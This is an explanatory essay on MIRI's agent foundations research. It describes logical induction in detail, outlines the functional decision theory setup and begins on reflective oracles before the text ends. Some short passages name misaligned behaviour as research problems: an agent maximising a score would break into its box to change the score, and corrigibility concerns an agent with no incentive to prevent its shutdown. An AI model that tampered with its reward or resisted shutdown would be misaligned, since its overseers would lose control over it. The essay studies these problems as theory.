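# Logical induction, functional decision theory and reflective oracles as tests of the agent foundations program

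## What did the agent foundations program bet on?

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that seeks a mathematical account of how an ideal agent inside the world should reason and choose. An agent here is anything that takes in information and picks actions in pursuit of goals. The research is meant as groundwork for aligning advanced AI, which means making it reliably pursue goals that benefit people. Much of the work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which made agent foundations the centre of its research in 2013. The team responsible left MIRI at the end of June 2024, according to *MIRI updates*.

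Three results from this program have drawn the most attention. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that programs can query about the likely output of other programs, or their own, without contradiction. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet had time to prove or refute. In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out functional decision theory, a rule for choosing when other parts of the world run or predict the chooser's reasoning.

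### From outreach to mathematics

Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, under the name Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), the founders at first wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the question of how to make such a system safe. From about 2006 it put most of its effort into outreach, including an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. When Singularity University bought the conference, the institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion, and MIRI (2013) announced the new name that January.

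In the same months, after a round of planning with more than twenty outside advisers, the staff cut back on outreach and moved the research budget towards mathematics. MIRI (2013) gave mostly practical reasons. Centres at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to do outreach on AI risk with a prestige that MIRI could not match. Good strategic research was hard to buy because few people could do it. But a mathematician can work on a precisely stated problem without being worried about AI. For example, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers had commented on a draft result within hours of its appearance on MIRI's blog. Many of the problems were still philosophical and too confused for anyone to state precisely. The staff pictured the work as passing from philosophy through mathematics to engineering, and they hoped to turn these problems into mathematical ones.

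The program was small. MIRI's *2013 in Review* records five workshops that year with 35 researchers, nearly all of them under thirty, and the first formal write-ups of several open problems. At the end of 2013 the institute had five full-time staff, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher. In the summer of 2015 the research team had three members.

### The problems on the agenda

In December 2014 MIRI announced a technical agenda with six supporting papers (MIRI, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). In the agenda, retitled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* in 2016, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has, how to make it tolerant of its designers' mistakes, and how to give it good goals. They chose problems that researchers could make progress on immediately, that few others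 were studying, that mattered for alignment in particular, and that people could not safely hand over to an AI system. For instance, they judged program verification crucial but left it out because an active community was already working on it.

Most of the agenda concerns what MIRI calls highly reliable agent design, and all three results belong there. It has four topics.

One of the program's problems is that of realistic world-models, or how an agent should learn about a world that it is part of. For example, a program may have to count its own processor among the objects that its plans might damage. The usual mathematics starts from a prior, an assignment of probabilities to hypotheses before any evidence comes in. Evidence then raises the probability of hypotheses that predicted it well and lowers the others. A hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence,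 so a reasoner can never learn it. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every environment a computer program could produce and gives more weight to simpler programs. Marcus Hutter built on it in 2000 with AIXI, an uncomputable model of an ideal learning agent that chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Both models place the agent outside its environment and have it exchange signals with that environment through a channel, whereas any physical machine is part of its environment.

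Decision theory is the study of what makes a choice a good one. The standard answer is expected utility. Give every outcome o a number U(o) for how desirable it is, and score each act a by

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. A one-in-ten chance of something worth 100, and otherwise nothing, scores 10, so a sure 20 beats it. The trouble sits in the words "if a". A deterministic program will in fact perform exactly one act, and someone has to say what the world would be like if it had performed another. Soares and Fallenstein's example is a prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy. In this game each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The copy will certainly make the same move as the original, though neither can influence the other. What should a player suppose about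 the copy while considering a move? And what if the opponent runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or matches it only 98 percent of the time?

This case closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969. You can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A predictor with an excellent record has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected you to take both.

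Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about claims that follow from what one already knows but would take too much computation to work out. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate it with a box of ramps and levers that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone may know exactly how the box is built and still not know which chute the ball will fall into. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that anyone who knows how the box is built also knows everything that follows from that.

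To study the matter exactly, researchers put the claims into a formal system, a precise language with axioms and mechanical rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms cover zero, adding one, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and a sentence is provable if some proof ends with it. A computer can check any proof and can search for one by going through all possible lists in order of length. If a proof exists, the search will find it, though possibly not within the lifetime of the universe. If none exists, the search may never end. Peano arithmetic can describe any computation, so one can write a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when the ball lands in the top chute, or when a distant digit of pi is 7.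 A theory of logical uncertainty has to specify what probability a reasoner should give such a sentence while the search is still running.

The last of the four topics is Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, which is the problem of how an agent can reason about one that is smarter than itself. The example is a program that designs its own replacement and must decide whether to trust it. The program cannot work out every move the replacement would make, because then the replacement would not be smarter. It could try to argue that its own reasoning is sound and that the replacement reasons the same way, so the replacement's reasoning is sound too. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem blocks this argument in formal logic. A consistent system at least as strong as Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, and such a system becomes inconsistent if it asserts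 its own soundness in general.

A simpler obstacle, the diagonal argument, shows why a program cannot in general predict itself. Suppose a perfect predictor could read the text of any program and output whether that program will print 0 or 1. A contrary program could then run the predictor on its own text (a standard trick lets a program obtain its own text) and print the other digit. Any answer the predictor gives about this program is false, and if the predictor never answers, the contrary program runs forever. So no predictor can be right about every program. The same argument applies to an agent that could always compute its next choice before making it, because it could use the forecast to do the opposite. Fully simulating itself would not help the agent either, because the simulation would have to contain another simulation, and so on without end.

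The agenda also covers two topics outside agent design proper. Corrigibility is the problem of making an agent accept correction. For example, the agent should shut down when its operators press a button but have no incentive to cause or prevent the press. Value learning is the problem of teaching an agent what people want. For example, an agent trained on scenes of happy people labelled "good" might conclude that it should build puppets that look happy.

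### The three claims in the bet

Behind the choice of problems stand three claims, and the bet pays off only if all of them hold.

MIRI's researchers claimed that advanced AI will be very hard to align unless people have a principled understanding of how it reasons. Both the agenda and MIRI (2015), a later statement of the institute's approach, support this claim with a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One solution lacked the usual capacitors and instead used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver, amplifying the signal of a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant would never have revealed this possibility, and a search process more capable than people would presumably find much stranger solutions. MIRI concluded that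 testing is essential but cannot be enough, and that designers also need a formal understanding of why the system should behave well outside the test.

Soares and Fallenstein thought that people might well build smarter-than-human systems out of heuristics that nobody understands, but doubted that anyone could then align them. Building powerful AI without theory therefore does not refute them. Their claim fails only if someone can align such a system without theory, for instance by training and monitoring it closely enough. The oscillator doesn't settle whether this is possible, because it shows that a search can surprise its designers but not how often they would catch the surprise in time.

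The agent foundations program also bet that researchers could reach the needed understanding by first solving idealised problems with unlimited computing power. MIRI asked what people would still be unable to do if the task were far easier, and its standard example is a computer the size of Jupiter told to make as much diamond as possible. Such a computer would be enough for some tasks. If a sealed box poses questions and scores each answer, the computer can treat every program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box, discard those that contradict the record, weight the rest by simplicity and pick the answers with the highest predicted score. This is in effect a bounded version of AIXI. It works only if the box is indestructible, because otherwise the best-scoring plan is probably to break in and change the score.

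The program receives no score for diamond, so it would have to look inside its own model of the world and count the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The hypotheses in the brute-force method are opaque programs in which nothing is labelled "carbon". Even a model with labelled atoms would lose those labels once the program learned that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Nobody could write the program even for an arbitrarily large computer, so MIRI inferred that the obstacle was a missing concept rather than a lack of computing speed.

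That inference is open to doubt, for a reason the agenda itself contains. Soares and Fallenstein remark that writing a rule by hand to recognise cats in pictures is implausibly difficult, while a system can learn to do it from examples. Perhaps a learning system could also acquire a usable concept of diamond, or of what its operators want, before anyone has defined one. MIRI would have to answer that nobody could be confident in what such a system had learned, and that answer depends on the claim about the limits of testing.

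The remaining claim is that solutions to idealised problems will carry over to real systems. The chief precedent is chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer with unlimited time could play perfectly, by searching the tree of all possible continuations and working backwards from the ends. No machine can do that in practice. By MIRI's count, Deep Blue beat the world champion forty-six years after Shannon's paper. It searched only part of the tree and relied on approximations, but its designers thought in terms of Shannon's tree. MIRI expected designers to use its own theories in the same way, as concepts rather than as programs to run. Its other favourite example was probability theory. Few people build a perfect Bayesian reasoner, but anyone who knows the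 theory can check a learning system for hypotheses that its prior rules out.

These precedents are successes picked in hindsight, and Soares and Fallenstein grant that in many fields application came before theory. Chess is also an unusually favourable example. Its rules were complete before Shannon began, so the ideal player and the practical one face the same game and differ only in speed. For an agent in the world, limits on computing may be part of the problem, and a theory that removes them may leave out what matters most. MIRI could point to AIXI as a closer precedent, since DeepMind's founders counted the completion of a thesis by Shane Legg, Hutter's collaborator, among four signs that the time had come to work on general AI. This is evidence that an idealised theory can encourage builders, but it doesn't show whether one has ever helped them find or prevent a fault in a system.

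Soares and Fallenstein expected the work to be useful whether smarter-than-human systems arrived in ten years or a hundred, and whatever their design. But in July 2016, a few weeks before making logical induction public, MIRI introduced a second agenda, on aligning systems built with machine learning, and assigned about half of its researchers' time to it (*New paper*, 2016).

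## What problem does logical induction solve, and how does it work?

Soares and Fallenstein's agenda left open what probability a reasoner should give a sentence of arithmetic while the search for a proof is still running. Logical induction is MIRI's most developed answer. It replaces the usual rules of probability with the weaker requirement that nobody with limited computing power can make unlimited money by betting against the reasoner. Its inventors also found a program that meets this requirement.

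### Why ordinary probability theory fails here

Someone who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of pi would sensibly put the probability that it is a 7 at 10 percent, but the rules of probability theory do not allow that answer. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies to this example the rule that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" is a theorem of arithmetic. Every sentence implies a theorem, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies this one, and a reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, similar reasoning forces the probability down to 0.

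Anyone with enough time can work out the digit without observing anything new, which is impossible for the result of a hidden coin toss. Bayes' theorem is a rule for learning from observations, but probability theory has no equivalent rule for learning by thinking.

One cannot just drop the offending rule, because it has a well-known defence. Frank Ramsey in 1931 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937 argued that a reasoner whose probabilities break the rules will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money however things turn out. But as the philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990, the argument here depends on a bookmaker who knows a logical fact that the reasoner does not. Anyone who takes bets on the digit at 10 percent will lose to someone who has computed it. To be safe from every such bookmaker, a reasoner would have to be logically omniscient.

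In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed relaxing the rule, so that B must be at least as probable as A only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. This leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof. Requiring them to be right eventually isn't enough, because a trivial program can do that for provable sentences. It gives every sentence probability 0, lists all proofs one after another, and changes a sentence's probability to 1 when its proof turns up. The hard part is to assign good probabilities before finding a proof, which this program doesn't attempt.

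### Two half-solutions

By early 2016 MIRI's researchers had two methods, each of which handled half of the problem. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and others had worked out inductive coherence, which concerns the logical relations between sentences. Write P_n(φ) for the probability that a reasoner gives the sentence φ on day n. Inductive coherence consists of three conditions:

- The probability of a contradiction tends to 0.
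- If a program can quickly write out a list φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, in which each sentence provably implies the next, then P_n(φ_n) converges.
- If a program can quickly write out a list of triples, and in each triple exactly one sentence is provably true, then the three probabilities in the nth triple on day n add up to ever closer to 1.

The last condition applies long before the reasoner can tell which member of a triple is true. It does not fix how to divide the probability among the three, so 98, 1 and 1 percent would satisfy it as well as a third each.

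Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor studied the statistical half of the problem. A reasoner that knows nothing bearing on a claim should give it a probability equal to the rate at which similar claims turn out true. For example, it should give 10 percent to the claim that a distant digit of pi is a 7. This is difficult because the reasoner may have to make many forecasts before learning whether the early ones were right. If the claims come in blocks that are all true or all false, the reasoner may see a billion true claims in a row and still have learned only one fact. The three researchers addressed this by looking at sublists of claims spaced so widely that each claim is settled before the next one comes up.

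Frequencies alone don't determine a probability, however, because a sentence belongs to many lists at once. "This digit is a 7" belongs to a list that makes the same claim about digits in different positions, and about a tenth of that list is true. It also belongs to a list that alternates between "this digit is a 7" and "the next digit is not a 7", about half of which is true. A reasoner needs to use logical relations between sentences as well as frequencies to keep forecasts from different lists consistent.

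Averaging the two methods does not help. Suppose a coherent reasoner gives 91 percent to the digit being a 7 and 1 percent to each of the nine other possibilities. These numbers add up to 100, so they pass the logical test. Averaging them with the correct 10 percent gives about 50 percent for a 7, which is still badly wrong. The statistical forecasts are also hard to repair by adjusting them until the sums come out right, because each sentence has logical ties to countless others, and a change that corrects one sum can upset another sum or a correct frequency. No single standard covered both kinds of error.

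### A market in sentences

Logical induction takes its standard from betting. It treats the probability of a sentence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. P_n(φ) = 0.75 then means that on day n anyone may buy shares of φ from the reasoner, or sell shares to it, at 75 cents each.

A deductive process is a program that produces a growing series of finite sets of proved sentences, D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on. For example, D_n could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. MIRI compares the process to a community of mathematicians and programmers who gradually settle conjectures and find bugs.

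In this theory, a world is any assignment of "true" or "false" to all sentences. On day n a world is still possible if it makes every sentence in D_n true and treats words like "and", "or" and "not" correctly. Before the proofs settle a given digit of pi, some possible worlds make it a 7 and others do not. Only one of these options is consistent with arithmetic, but a reasoner with limited time cannot yet tell which.

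A trader is a program that issues orders to buy or sell shares each day. Its orders can depend on all prices up to and including that day's, but their size must vary continuously with those prices. The theory covers only efficiently computable traders, which write their orders for day n in polynomial time. The number of steps they take can grow with n, but no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.

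A trader's worth in a given world is its cash plus the value its shares have in that world. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example with Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents, for a net cost of $2.47. Once the process has proved the arithmetic, the trader's worth is $1.53 in worlds where the conjecture is false. In worlds where it is true, the trader owes a dollar on the share it sold, so its worth is $0.53.

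A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over every day and every world still possible on that day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. Such a trader risks a limited sum and can gain without limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof arrives on day t, the shares are worthless in some possible worlds, so the trader could be down by up to t/2 dollars. From then on, all its shares are worth a dollar in every possible world, and it gains 50 cents a day forever.

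A trader can also exploit a market without buying a provable sentence. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is. The trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once the process proves "φ or ψ", in every possible world at least one set of ten shares pays $10, so the trader is at least $5 ahead. If it can repeat this at the same prices, it exploits the market.

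The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion relative to a given deductive process. The criterion weakens the Dutch book argument by counting only bookmakers with limited computing power. A reasoner that meets it can still learn a great deal, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) briefly explains why. If a pattern in logic can be spotted efficiently and the prices ignore it, a trader can use it to make money. Prices that no efficient trader can exploit must therefore come to reflect every such pattern.

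### How the algorithm sets prices

It is not obvious that such prices exist. Consider a sentence χ that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and traders profit by buying it. If the price is 50 cents or more, χ is false and they profit by selling. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would balance the orders. Their orders must therefore change continuously with the price, so that between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither.

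The algorithm first lists all efficiently computable traders as pairs of a program and a polynomial, because no program can always tell whether another program runs in polynomial time. To compute a trader's orders for day n, the algorithm runs its program for at most the number of steps given by its polynomial at n. If the program finishes in time with a valid set of orders, the algorithm uses them. Otherwise, the trader does nothing that day. Every efficient trader appears in the list, because some polynomial bounds its running time.

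Next, the algorithm caps each trader's losses. For a budget of b dollars, it shrinks the trader's orders so that the trader cannot lose more than b dollars in any world still possible. If the original trader would already have lost that much, the algorithm stops its orders. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so with a large enough budget the cap never affects it.

The algorithm then merges all these traders into one trading firm. Trader number k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b) and joins on day k, so the firm consults only finitely many traders on any day. Each trader appears with every budget, but the firm can still work out its orders in finite time because budgets above a certain size make no difference. If some trader exploits the market, so does the firm, because it receives a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains, while the other members' weighted losses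 never total more than $2.

The last step is to find prices at which the firm cannot gain. The algorithm knows the firm's orders for today as a function of today's prices, which it has yet to choose. Consider the following way to adjust a price p of a sentence:

new p = p + (shares the firm would buy at these prices), cut off at 0 and 1,

where a sale counts as a negative purchase. This rule turns any list of prices between 0 and 1 into another such list, and it does so continuously. By a theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer, every continuous map of this kind has a fixed point, meaning a list of prices that the map leaves unchanged. At a fixed point the firm either leaves a sentence alone, buys it at $1 or sells it at $0. Nobody can profit from buying a share for a dollar or giving one away for free, so the firm gains nothing in any world.

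Suppose, for example, that the firm has only two members. At price p, the first wants to buy 0.8 − p shares of a sentence and has weight 1/4, and the second wants to buy 0.2 − p shares and has weight 1/8. The firm's total order is then (0.8 − p)/4 + (0.2 − p)/8, which is zero when p is 0.60. At this price, after weighting, the first member buys 0.05 shares and the second sells 0.05. The market price is the average of the members' opinions, 0.8 and 0.2, weighted by 1/4 and 1/8.

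A fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the program tries lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. The firm's total gain over all days is then less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar, so the firm does not exploit the market. Since the firm would exploit the market if any efficient trader did, no efficient trader does.

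### A distant digit of pi

The digits of pi illustrate this for a particular probability. The Ackermann function Ack grows so fast that nobody could write out Ack(4, 4) in decimal. Let φ_n be the sentence "the Ack(n, n)th digit of pi is a 7". A program can write down φ_n almost at once, but working out whether it is true takes a very long time. Suppose that on each day n the market prices φ_n at 0.05.

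A trader can profit from this by buying one share of φ_n, waiting until the deductive process has settled whether the sentence is true, and then repeating this with that day's sentence. Each share costs 5 cents and about one in ten pays out a dollar, so after a thousand settled shares the trader has spent $50 and collected about $100. To limit its computing time, the trader spends only a limited number of steps each day checking whether its last share has been settled, and treats the share as unsettled until it gets an answer.

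The trader's losses have a limit. It never holds more than one unsettled share, so it has only 5 cents at risk at any time. It may go through many digits at first without a 7. But if the frequency of 7s among its purchases tends to 10 percent, its receipts per share will from some point on stay above, say, 8 cents, so it can be behind overall only during a finite opening stretch. Its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market.

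To meet the continuity requirement, the trader can buy a full share when the price is below 0.06, nothing when it is above 0.08, and a proportional amount in between. The same argument works if the price is below 0.10 by a fixed margin on infinitely many days, however scattered. If the price is too high, say 0.15, a trader can sell shares, collecting 15 cents for each and paying out 10 cents on average. The price of φ_n on day n must therefore approach 0.10.

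In the algorithm itself, the pressure on prices comes from other traders' losses. The firm always gains less than a dollar in total, so nearly everything this trader wins must come from other members who sell too cheaply. Their budgets are limited, so they cannot do this forever.

The example assumes that 7s appear among the digits of pi with a frequency of 10 percent, both overall and in every sublist that an efficient trader could pick out, even with the help of the market prices. Mathematicians have not proved this, though nobody knows of a pattern in the digits. The price of 0.10 is temporary, because once the deductive process settles a particular digit, the price of the sentence about that digit goes to 0 or 1.

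### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove many other results in the same way, by describing a trader who would profit if the result were false.

Every sentence's price converges to a limit. If a price kept moving below 40 cents and above 60 cents forever, a trader could buy one share whenever it was low and sell it whenever it was high, gaining at least 20 cents each time. The limiting prices are also coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability and define a distribution over all the consistent ways of completing the axioms. The prices of theorems converge to 1 and those of refutable sentences to 0. Sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute have limiting prices strictly between 0 and 1.

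Other theorems concern the prices of sentences before they are proved. One example involves a program that takes an extremely long time to run and always prints 0, 1 or 2, although there is no general proof that it does. For any particular input n, one can prove that it does by running the program. The sentences "on input n the program prints 0, 1 or 2" are easy to write down, and the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 1, even though its proof may not turn up until long after day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan. After Hardy had verified enough of Ramanujan's unproved claims, he had reason to trust new ones before he could prove them. The sum of the prices of "it prints 0", "it prints 1" and "it prints 2" also approaches 1, however hard it is to find out which is true. Inductive coherence, which the new criterion implies, addressed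 this half of the problem.

The result for pi is a special case of a theorem about lists that look random to efficient traders. The market is also guaranteed a form of calibration. If it prices infinitely many sentences in a list near 80 percent, and the proportion of those sentences that are true converges, the limit is about 80 percent. The proportion may not converge even when the forecasts are good. Suppose a list is divided into blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences, and the truth of each whole block depends on whether one distant digit of pi is even. A good forecaster would give every sentence 50 percent, but the proportion of true sentences so far would swing up and down forever, so the forecaster would look badly calibrated on most days.

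Sentences can also be about the market's own prices. If a program can efficiently list sentences of the form "the price of φ_n on day n is between 0.6 and 0.7", the market comes to price them near 1 when they are true and near 0 when they are false, except in borderline cases. The diagonal argument's contrary program defeats only predictors that must answer yes or no, whereas the market can set prices in between. For example, suppose the nth sentence in a list is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.8. The price approaches 0.8 and ends up so close that efficient traders cannot tell which side it will fall on, and the sentences look true to them about 80 percent of the time.

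The results on self-trust bear on Vingean reflection, where Gödel's theorem prevents a formal system from proving its own soundness. Roughly speaking, a logical inductor's present price for a sentence, conditional on its later price being above 95 percent, is at least about 95 percent. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic also becomes confident as n increases that no proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic has f(n) or fewer steps. But it never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The axioms cannot settle that sentence, so its price does not converge to 0 or 1.

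Finally, the same criterion covers learning about the physical world from observation as well as learning by thought. Suppose the language contains extra symbols that the axioms do not constrain, and let these stand for a stream of observations, each 0 or 1. In the limit, a logical inductor gives every finite sequence of observations at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's prior, also called the universal semimeasure, gives it. The reverse does not hold, because the universal semimeasure gives zero probability to the set of all consistent completions of Peano arithmetic, while a logical inductor gives it positive probability.

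The breadth of these results is the main argument for the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that one might want in a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have only two, that a computer can run it and that no efficient trader can exploit it, and ten others follow. Many of these properties go back to philosophers and logicians of the 1950s and 1960s, so the team did not choose them to suit the algorithm. However, some of the ten hold only in the limit or with errors that may shrink very slowly. No method could have all seventeen. For example, Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that a reasoner that becomes certain of a general law about all numbers as it checks more and more cases cannot also be computable, be open-minded about unproved sentences, and meet a weak form of coherence.

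### What the theorems leave out

Most of these guarantees are asymptotic, so they describe what happens in the limit and not on any given day. Changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days provably yields another logical inductor. For example, the prices on the first billion days could be arbitrary, and the criterion would still hold.

It is also impossible to calculate in general how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any sentence and give a day by which, if the sentence is provable, its price would be above 99 percent for good, and could do the same for every other level below 100 percent. Then one could find out whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while also checking whether the price is ever below one of these levels after its deadline. If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price eventually stays below 100 percent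 by some margin, so the second search succeeds for a level close enough to 100 percent. But no program can decide provability in arithmetic, so no program can compute these deadlines for every sentence. This holds for every logical inductor.

The algorithm is also unusable in practice. Each day it searches through lists of possible prices until it finds one that works against a firm made up of a growing number of traders. Garrabrant and colleagues write that its running time is not well defined, because it depends on the order in which one lists the traders and the rational numbers. They also note that it is not a method for making decisions. It has no goals or actions, and it does not choose which questions to think about or how much effort to spend on each. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory sets no upper limit on what a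 reasoner with given resources can achieve and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task will need. A theory that did so could make some machine learning experiments unnecessary by predicting their results.

On its own, the criterion guarantees almost nothing, since it allows any behaviour at all during the first billion years. But it does exclude some reasoners. For example, a program that gives every sentence probability 0 until a proof arrives eventually reaches the right answer on every theorem, but a trader can exploit it by buying theorems from a predictable list before they are proved.

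The proof for this particular algorithm also sets a limit on each trader's winnings that holds on every day, which the criterion alone does not. The firm always gains less than $1, and the weighted losses of its other members never exceed $2. The weighted winnings of trader k with budget b therefore stay below $3, so the trader itself can never win more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. If the trader who buys 7s at 5 cents were tenth in the list and had a budget of $10, it could win at most 3 × 2^20 dollars, or about $3.1 million. At a gain of 5 cents a share, it could buy some 63 million underpriced shares before the prices had to improve. If it were thousandth in the list, that number would have more than 300 digits. The limit is therefore too large to be useful in practice. Gentler weights than 2^(−k) would lower these figures, but the inventors say that they preferred clarity to efficiency.

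Garrabrant and colleagues admit that the algorithm is impractical, but argue that the right comparison is with Solomonoff's theory of prediction rather than with working software. Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable, but its basic recipe is to consult many experts, reward those that predict well and penalise complicated ones. This recipe is common in statistics and machine learning, where ensemble methods combine many models into one forecast. The researchers hope that logical induction will lead to a similar recipe for reasoning about logical facts. Its experts are traders, which need not predict anything themselves. If the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to less than a dollar, a trader can buy both and so correct the prices without using the sentence's meaning. The researchers also expect that engineers will find it easier to build reliable systems if they can relate their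 approximations to an ideal algorithm that provably behaves well. The designers of variational autoencoders, a type of neural network, could relate theirs to Bayesian inference in this way.

The comparison supports the reply only in part. Solomonoff's predictor has a much stronger guarantee: its total error exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant, which grows only in proportion to the length of the shortest program for that predictor. With the weights in the logical induction algorithm, the allowance doubles with each place in the list, and the number of programs doubles with each additional bit of length, so the allowance grows far faster with program length. The comparison also doesn't show that the people who developed ensemble methods took the recipe from Solomonoff's theory, since an idealised theory and a practical method can resemble each other simply because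 both are sensible. The reply does show that an asymptotic theory can clearly define good reasoning. The theorems can't settle whether such a theory helps anyone build a reasoner, which depends on later work.

### From beliefs to decisions

The lack of a rule for action was the gap that further theory could most directly address. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the idea from beliefs to choices. Its agent faces a sequence of decisions and need not know the logical consequences of what it knows. It considers hypotheses that recommend options and promise rewards. Roughly, a rational agent of this kind tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows those that keep their promises of high rewards.

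For example, suppose an agent must choose every day between 5 cents and a ticket that pays a dollar if a distant digit of pi, different each day, is a 7. Two hypotheses recommend the ticket, but one predicts an average payoff of 10 cents and the other predicts 50. The ticket pays about 10 cents on average, so an agent that tests both hypotheses will come to rely on the first and take the ticket, without computing any of the digits in advance.

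Testing is necessary because an agent usually learns the reward only for the option it took. If it never tries an option, it may never find out that a hypothesis recommending it was right. Bets in the market for sentences don't have this problem, because the deductive process settles each sentence whether or not anyone has bought it. The agent can test less and less often, so that the average reward it loses per decision by testing shrinks towards zero, but it can never stop altogether.

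Oesterheld and colleagues are especially interested in games, where the other players may be predicting the agent. Assuming logical omniscience leads to contradictions if the environment can contain a description of the agent itself, so their theory drops the assumption. They prove a folk theorem about the strategies that several such agents can converge to when they play against each other. In game theory, a folk theorem typically shows that a wide range of outcomes is stable, including cooperation that a single round of the game would not support. Such a result rules out little, so the theory may allow cooperation between learning agents without predicting it.

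The theory shares logical induction's weakness on speed, because it guarantees that every hypothesis will be tested infinitely often but not when the agent will start to choose well. A rule for games also raises the problem of how agents can hold accurate beliefs about one another when each is at least as complicated as the other's model of it. A 2025 framework for multi-agent learning uses reflective oracles to build an inductor for this purpose.

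## What do reflective oracles make possible?

An agent that shares its world with other agents needs accurate beliefs about what they will do. It could try running their programs, but if two agents do this to each other, neither ever finishes, because the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game of matching pennies to explain why more computing power does not help. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs and each can correctly forecast the other's choice. If the first player chooses heads, the second will forecast this and choose tails. But the first will forecast that and choose tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it chose heads. Every other pair of choices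 leads to a similar contradiction.

An agent with a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can tell whether any ordinary program will ever stop, could predict every ordinary program but not another agent with a halting oracle. Similarly, AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses contains an agent like itself. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that the problem recurs whenever the predictor and its hypotheses can both use a deterministic oracle, because the best predictor over those hypotheses needs more than the oracle provides.

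### What the oracle must answer

A reflective oracle avoids this by sometimes answering at random. Programs in this theory can toss coins and can put queries to the oracle. A query consists of a program T and a fraction p between 0 and 1, and it asks whether T, with access to this same oracle, outputs 1 with a probability above p. If T always stops and outputs either 0 or 1, the rules are:

- If the probability is above p, the oracle must answer yes.
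- If the probability is below p, the oracle must answer no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any odds.

Every call uses fresh randomness, so the same question may get different answers. A program can still estimate another program's output probability to any precision. It asks the oracle whether the probability is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, halving the range each time. Ten questions narrow the range to about a thousandth.

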